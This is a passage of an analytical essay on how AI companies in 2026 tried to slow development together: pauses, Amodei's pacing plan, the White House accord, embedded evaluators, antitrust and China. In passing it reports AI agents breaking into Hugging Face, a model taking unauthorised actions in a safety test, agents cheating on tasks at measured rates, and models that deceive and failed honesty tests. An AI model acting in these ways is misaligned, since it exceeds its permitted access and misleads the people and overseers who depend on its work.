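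Investors have reacted strongly to other news about OpenAI. In October, shares in AI companies fell after a report that its annual revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). OpenAI was still privately owned, so it had no share price with which to measure any penalty for the escape.

Staff faced more serious consequences, though not the kind that the theory of reputation suggests. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, accusing all three of mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the escape. Korbak was also the contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently, and he said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026)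 reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the incident.

Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but the three wrote that the company's handling of the matter was making their former colleagues "afraid to speak". If they are right about that, rivals and customers will take longer to learn of any future carelessness, because employees are usually the first to see it. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff who report breaches and not to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Such promises may do more to discourage corner-cutting than further commitments on testing.

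Politicians responded more forcefully than customers did. Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). The Republican Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The senators were requesting answers, not imposing penalties, but their requests made a law binding both OpenAI and its rivals more likely.

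The largest visible consequence was delay. OpenAI held back some of its most advanced training runs after the escape and spent more of its computing power on monitoring. The House Democrats wrote that by late October it had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Delay hurts a company that is racing its competitors, so this is the best evidence that the incident changed how OpenAI behaved. But OpenAI imposed most of the delay on itself and could end the pause when it liked, which is why the lawmakers asked it to wait for independent oversight.

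### Do buyers read scorecards?

Customers can punish carelessness only if they can tell which companies are careless, and several organisations now publish comparisons. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 gave Anthropic the top grade, a C+, and xAI a D. Such grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

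Other scorecards measure behaviour instead. On a tracker that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, the share of runs in which AI agents cheated ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

Buyers have a selfish reason to care about these cheating rates, because an agent that cheats on a programming task may give them software that doesn't work. They have no such reason to care about safeguards against bioweapons. If each instance of cheating costs $20 to find and repair, and agents cheat as often at work as in the tests, the agent that cheats least is worth $12.40 more per task than the one that cheats most. That would be an overestimate if the tests made cheating unusually tempting.

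Whether buyers will act on such figures is still unknown. They may respond more readily to quality they can judge for themselves. OpenAI's revenue growth was reportedly stagnating in December 2026 after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Cheating is harder for customers to notice than poor quality, especially if the work looks finished.

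Buyers also learn little about any one model from a grade for the whole company. If they respond to scorecards at all, they will need scores for each model, updated with every release.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is the closest thing the industry has to a trade association for safety. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to test and protect advanced models, and it helped set up a fund for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about threats, worrying new capabilities and weaknesses in their models.

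That work could make restraint easier by helping members tell a breach from an unusual method, as the Sugar Institute's meetings did.

But the Forum lacks the powers that made the nuclear industry's INPO effective. It does not inspect its members, rank them or report them to a regulator. xAI, whose safety record drew the most open criticism from other developers in 2025, was not among the six companies above. In these respects the Forum is more like Responsible Care in its early years, except that it has not promised to police anyone.

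### The case for a race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a company can improve the whole industry by example. If one company adopted a good safety practice and did well, customers and employees would ask other companies why they hadn't done the same. Rivals would then compete to be safer, which Anthropic's leaders call a "race to the top."

The spread of safety frameworks supports this. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind became the third in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. All three did so voluntarily. Anthropic has likewise promised to match a competitor's better safety measures, and it now publishes dated goals that outsiders can check. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met one of these goals almost three months early, building an automated system to find ways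 around its safeguards against biological weapons.

The usual reply is that safety is hard for outsiders to see, so companies will compete over the parts that are visible. A framework is easy to see and copy, but it is much harder to see whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts on a Sunday night, or to copy a company that does this well. OpenAI had a detailed framework in the summer of 2026 and still failed for weeks to notice what its agents were doing. The companies have also copied each other's exceptions. OpenAI wrote its clause about careless rivals in April 2025, and within a year Google and Anthropic had frameworks that also depended on what competitors do, though Anthropic gives its own reasons for the change.

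AI companies seem to be in a race to the top on the safety rules they publish, but it is unproven whether this extends to the care they take day to day. The race's most lasting effect may be on the law. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

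These laws add the penalty that the promises of 2023 and 2024 lacked. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. OpenAI took in that much about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue for breaking its rules on general-purpose models, which would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI at that quarter's rate. Fining a company for breaking its own promises, as California does, also gives it a reason to promise less, so the law also needs a minimum standard that companies can't write for themselves.

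## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

California and the EU can fine an AI company for breaking safety rules, but neither limits how fast it may develop AI. In 2026 several leading companies called for ways to slow the whole field, because none wanted to slow down alone. Their efforts are the closest thing so far to a test of whether AI developers will slow down if their rivals do.

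### From wishing to asking

In February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Semafor reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's, Demis Hassabis, had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulators' involvement. Economists call such remarks cheap talk because speakers can make or abandon them without penalty.

In June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic did not offer to pause by itself, arguing that this would only change who led the field. It argued that a credible slowdown needed leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. It wrote that training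 runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026) and that whoever secretly carried on could inherit the lead.

According to the legal publication Lawfare, one leading company expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This conditional promise is an opening move in a Stag Hunt. But it takes effect only when rivals can prove that they have slowed, and in mid-2026 they had no agreed way to do so.

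The employees' statement followed in July. The website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, although one press count was above 1,200. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

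John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. That could matter in a Stag Hunt. But the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player that intends to rush may also want its rival to believe it will hold back. In the earlier example with a hazard of 1.2, a firm that races earns more if its rival paces, so it would promise to pace whatever it intended to do. Messages still helped players in Charness's experiments with this kind of game. The statement may likewise have made restraint easier, but it gave the companies no evidence of what their rivals would do.

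### Two pauses in August

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, but within weeks two companies had partly done so.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, confirms a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to do whatever earns it a reward. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. OpenAI said it took these steps because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because it had determined on 7 August that Astra, a model it was developing, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks.

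At first, Anthropic did not seem to be slowing down. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Around the start of September it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links that pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own.

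Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a result of the July statement. The timing fits, but each company had just had a serious incident and needed to repair its test environments before it could safely continue. Either might have paused even without rivals. Better evidence of reciprocity would be a company that had no incident and slowed down because a competitor did.

The pauses were also small. If a company releases a major model every three months, two weeks is about 15% of the time between releases. Both companies were slowing or restricting some of their work, but "neither is stopping", as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) put it.

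The companies did make sacrifices, however. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. At the end of September, OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). A company that only wanted to look careful could have given up less. But a dishonest model is also a poor product, so the cancellation is weaker evidence than it might seem that OpenAI is willing to make sacrifices for outsiders.

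### Amodei's plan

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan for slowing the whole industry. Amodei thought this was urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents might do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

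His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

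Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two depend on rivals and governments.

Amodei wants companies to pace themselves, which means they keep training but take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they have. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous one would behave. Current models deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study this behavior directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the chance of a serious failure.

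This answers an old objection to pausing, that nobody knew what to do with the time. It also sets a demanding standard. Two weeks of repairs in August are a very small part of a year or two, and companies under pressure to catch up might use any time they gained to make models more capable.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

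- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. That could help them agree on what counts as cutting a corner, as weekly meetings did for the sugar refiners.

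None of these four layers slows anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

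Unlike INPO in the nuclear industry, the accord has no insurer or regulator backing it. The auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's board. A board that took the audit seriously could stop a reckless project, but rivals would learn nothing from the audit unless the company published it.

The government's role remained unsettled. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A task force at that level could make the companies' promises more credible, but only if the companies expected it to act against any company that broke its promises.

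### From voluntary steps to a proposed law

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed that Congress make five requirements law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily. At the end of the month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

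The move towards legislation makes sense if voluntary restraint has reached its limit. A company can adopt evaluators on its own without losing much, but how much it loses by adopting a speed limit depends on whether its rivals have one too. Amodei's five requirements therefore get harder for a company to follow alone as the list goes on.

The steps taken during the year differ in how much they told rivals and in what a company would lose by reversing them.

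| Step | Kind | Who can check it | Penalty for reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Cheap talk | Nobody, since it promises no action | None |
| Promise to pause if others verifiably do | Conditional promise | Nobody, until rivals have paused | Some loss of trust |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses | Unilateral acts | Mainly the companies' own staff | None, as both chose when to resume |
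| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Unilateral act that allows verification | The evaluators | Public embarrassment if they left or objected |
| White House accord, September | Joint promise with no legal force | Each company's auditor and board | Political displeasure |

A verified commitment would require several companies to accept the same limit and outsiders to confirm that each was keeping to it. None of these steps qualifies. Anthropic's evaluators come closest, but they can verify only what one company does.

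### What an embedded evaluator can and can't see

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve a problem found in most of the theory, which is that rivals can't see how careful a company is. An evaluator who works inside the company can watch a training run in progress and ask why staff ignored a warning. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

An evaluator invited in by a company can lose access if the company dislikes the findings, whereas a bank can't send away its supervisor, who works for the government. Much also depends on the staff who talk to the evaluator. The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn included METR's contact, though OpenAI did not link the dismissal to METR's work. Amodei now proposes a legal right of access, which would be more reliable than an invitation.

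Competitors also need to hear about a pause soon enough to match it. OpenAI now aims to alert its own teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. In July it needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing. But the new targets only help OpenAI learn of a problem sooner. It publicly described its two-week training pause in the past tense, and Anthropic also disclosed its own pause after the fact, so a competitor willing to match either one would have heard too late to do so while it lasted.

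An evaluator who works at several companies could shorten that second delay. METR has investigated the incident at OpenAI, and Anthropic has asked it to review the one at Anthropic. If every leading developer admitted the same evaluator, it could confirm to all of them that each was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing anyone's methods. Fides, the Swiss firm, did something similar with cartel members' sales figures. But a mistake or a lapse in the evaluator's independence would then mislead all the developers at once.

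Anthropic learns little about its rivals by letting evaluators inspect its own work. It may still benefit, because a rival that fears being secretly overtaken has less reason to race if it trusts the evaluators' reports. The benefit is greatest when rivals would prefer to hold back if others did. A rival that would race anyway could use the same reports to learn when Anthropic was going slowly.

Detection is also of little use without a penalty. California's largest fine for a company that breaks its own framework is $1 million. If a company could gain $100 million by skipping a set of tests, it would still come out $99 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Evaluators would deter it only if their findings led customers to leave, a government to stop the release or rivals to end their own restraint. None of the companies has publicly said which of these it expects. Axelrod advised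 being clear about retaliation, but no leading developer has announced what it would do if another broke the accord, perhaps because a company that threatened to race would look reckless.

### An earlier design for pausing together

Alaga and Schuett had already proposed a more exact, five-step scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work of their own. Researchers then study the danger and put safeguards in place, and the developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

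Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run a coordinated pause, from weakest to strongest. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire a single auditor that tests all their models, or obey a law that requires them to pause.

OpenAI's conduct in August matches the first two steps fairly well, since evidence about Astra's abilities was one of its reasons for slowing down. The third step is missing, because the scheme would have required every company training a model of similar ability to stop the related work, and no competitor announced a pause because of OpenAI's finding about Astra. OpenAI publicly described its slowdown eleven days after that finding.

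That third step changes a company's incentives to look for danger. A developer that finds a problem and pauses alone falls behind its rivals. If they have to pause too, it still loses time but keeps its place, so it has less reason to avoid a test that its model might fail. This seems to be the strongest argument for the scheme, and it applies even to a company that cares only about its competitive position.

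It could also be abused. A company that had just released the best model on the market might be tempted to call a borderline result a failure, because a pause would delay its rivals' next models. The trigger therefore has to be a test that outsiders can repeat, and the pause has to cover only work that shares the danger. Amodei's proposals instead prioritize steady limits on speed over emergency stops. Steady limits are harder to manipulate this way, but companies can't follow them until they agree on how to measure progress.

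### Whether competition law stands in the way

Alaga and Schuett had already named competition law (antitrust law in the US) as a major obstacle. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to produce less. An agreement to delay better products is uncomfortably close to an agreement to produce less, whatever the motive.

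A concern for safety is not a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying competition made AI dangerous would face the same difficulty.

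The law treats independent decisions differently from agreements. If Anthropic pauses for its own reasons and OpenAI then decides to do the same, they have made no agreement. Game theorists describe this kind of restraint in conditional strategies such as Tit for Tat, where each player watches the others and responds, and it is therefore the kind most likely to be legal.

Announcing the strategy is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused the advertising company Valassis of inviting its only significant rival to collude. Valassis had told investors on a call that it would stop fighting for the rival's customers, but would return to a price war if the rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. A public promise to slow down if competitors verifiably do the same has a similar form. A regulator may be more sympathetic because the promise concerns safety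 instead of price, but a cautious lawyer would still worry.

It is debatable how much of the legal obstacle is real. The Lawfare article argues that both real and perceived uncertainty about the law discourages safety cooperation, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Shared tests and warnings about dangers carry much less legal risk than limits on output. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support, and Anthropic asks for a "lawful" mechanism. So the law does not prevent the companies from adopting evaluators, publishing results or pausing separately, but it does discourage an agreement with fixed terms and a penalty, which is the only thing that would make a joint slowdown dependable.

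A government could remove that obstacle by exempting a specific agreement or by requiring the slowdown. A requirement seems better because it would bind companies that refused to sign and would not depend on competitors meeting in private to decide how much to restrain themselves.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the companies are trying to capture their regulator by asking for rules that would protect them. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief lists this among the complaints about the July statement, along with virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of an industry asking Washington to stop work that it could stop on its own.

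Amodei lends the charge some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. A rule that slows every company equally preserves their ranking, which benefits the leaders most. Large companies can also afford evaluators, audits and 20% more computing for monitoring more easily than newcomers can. Given the history of cartels, outsiders have good reason to be wary when competitors all say they want to do less.

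Other details don't fit the charge well. Amodei opposes two things a company seeking protection would usually want from a lenient national law, which are overriding stricter state laws and shielding the company from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. And if a speed limit applied only to the most advanced models, it would slow the leaders while others caught up.

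Whether a rule amounts to regulatory capture depends on which developers it slows. Requirements that cost every developer the same, whatever its size, would protect the leading companies, while limits that apply only above a high level of capability would restrict them most. The July statement was too vague to put in either group, which is partly why it attracted suspicion.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's proposed legislation but thinks that the strategy behind it, Anthropic's "race to the top", is self-defeating. In hiring, for example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up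 the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that the standard it sets is still "woefully inadequate".

Mowshowitz points out that recruits who want to please Anthropic may also exaggerate how much a safety practice influenced them. Even so, the hiring story describes a real penalty that works without an agreement or a regulator. A company that can't recruit the best researchers quickly loses something it values. The penalty applies only to practices that researchers know and care about, and it would weaken if the careless company paid more.

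The complaint that companies could stop by themselves is partly fair. They could have gone further, and in August they showed they could stop some work without government help. But a company that stops alone doesn't remove the danger from its rivals. That is why Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

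### Does slowing down hand the lead to China?

All six companies that signed the accord are American. The accord does not include Chinese developers or anyone who trains open-weight models, which others can download and run themselves. Nobody can withdraw such a model once it is public, so a slowdown among a few closed companies would delay the dangers of misuse only until an open model of similar ability appeared.

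The objection is strong if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, because a leader that slows down alone can gain only as much time as it is ahead. Suppose the Americans are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue as before. The lead disappears after a year, in which the Americans make the progress that would otherwise have taken them six months, so they gain six months for safety work. At 80% of full speed the lead lasts two and a half years, but they still gain only six months.

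That is less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The result changes if something also slows the Chinese developers. The figures below again assume a six-month lead and American companies working at half speed.

| Speed of Chinese developers | How long the lead lasts | Extra time gained for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 year | 6 months |
| 75% | 2 years | 1 year |
| 60% | 5 years | 2.5 years |
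| 50% | Indefinitely | No limit |

This is why Amodei combines pacing with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not waste it. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, an American slowdown might also slow them without new controls, because they would have less to copy. But they might catch up faster than the table indicates if American researchers kept publishing their methods.

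So the objection limits how long American companies can slow down without China, but it doesn't show that they can't slow down at all. The limit depends on the size of their lead, which nobody can measure exactly. The objection is weakest against the steps that cause the least delay, such as embedded evaluators and better monitoring.

Export controls may, however, make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing technology with a laggard keeps it out of the race, and export controls withhold that kind of technology. A state that the leader has cut off from chips has little to lose by racing. Export controls would give China a reason to agree only if they could be eased in return for verified restraint.

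The two governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced around the time of a state visit by President Xi. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but days later Trump rejected calls to go further, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline would let each government learn sooner about an accident in the other country, but it would not show how fast either was developing its next model. A joint slowdown could not last long without that information.
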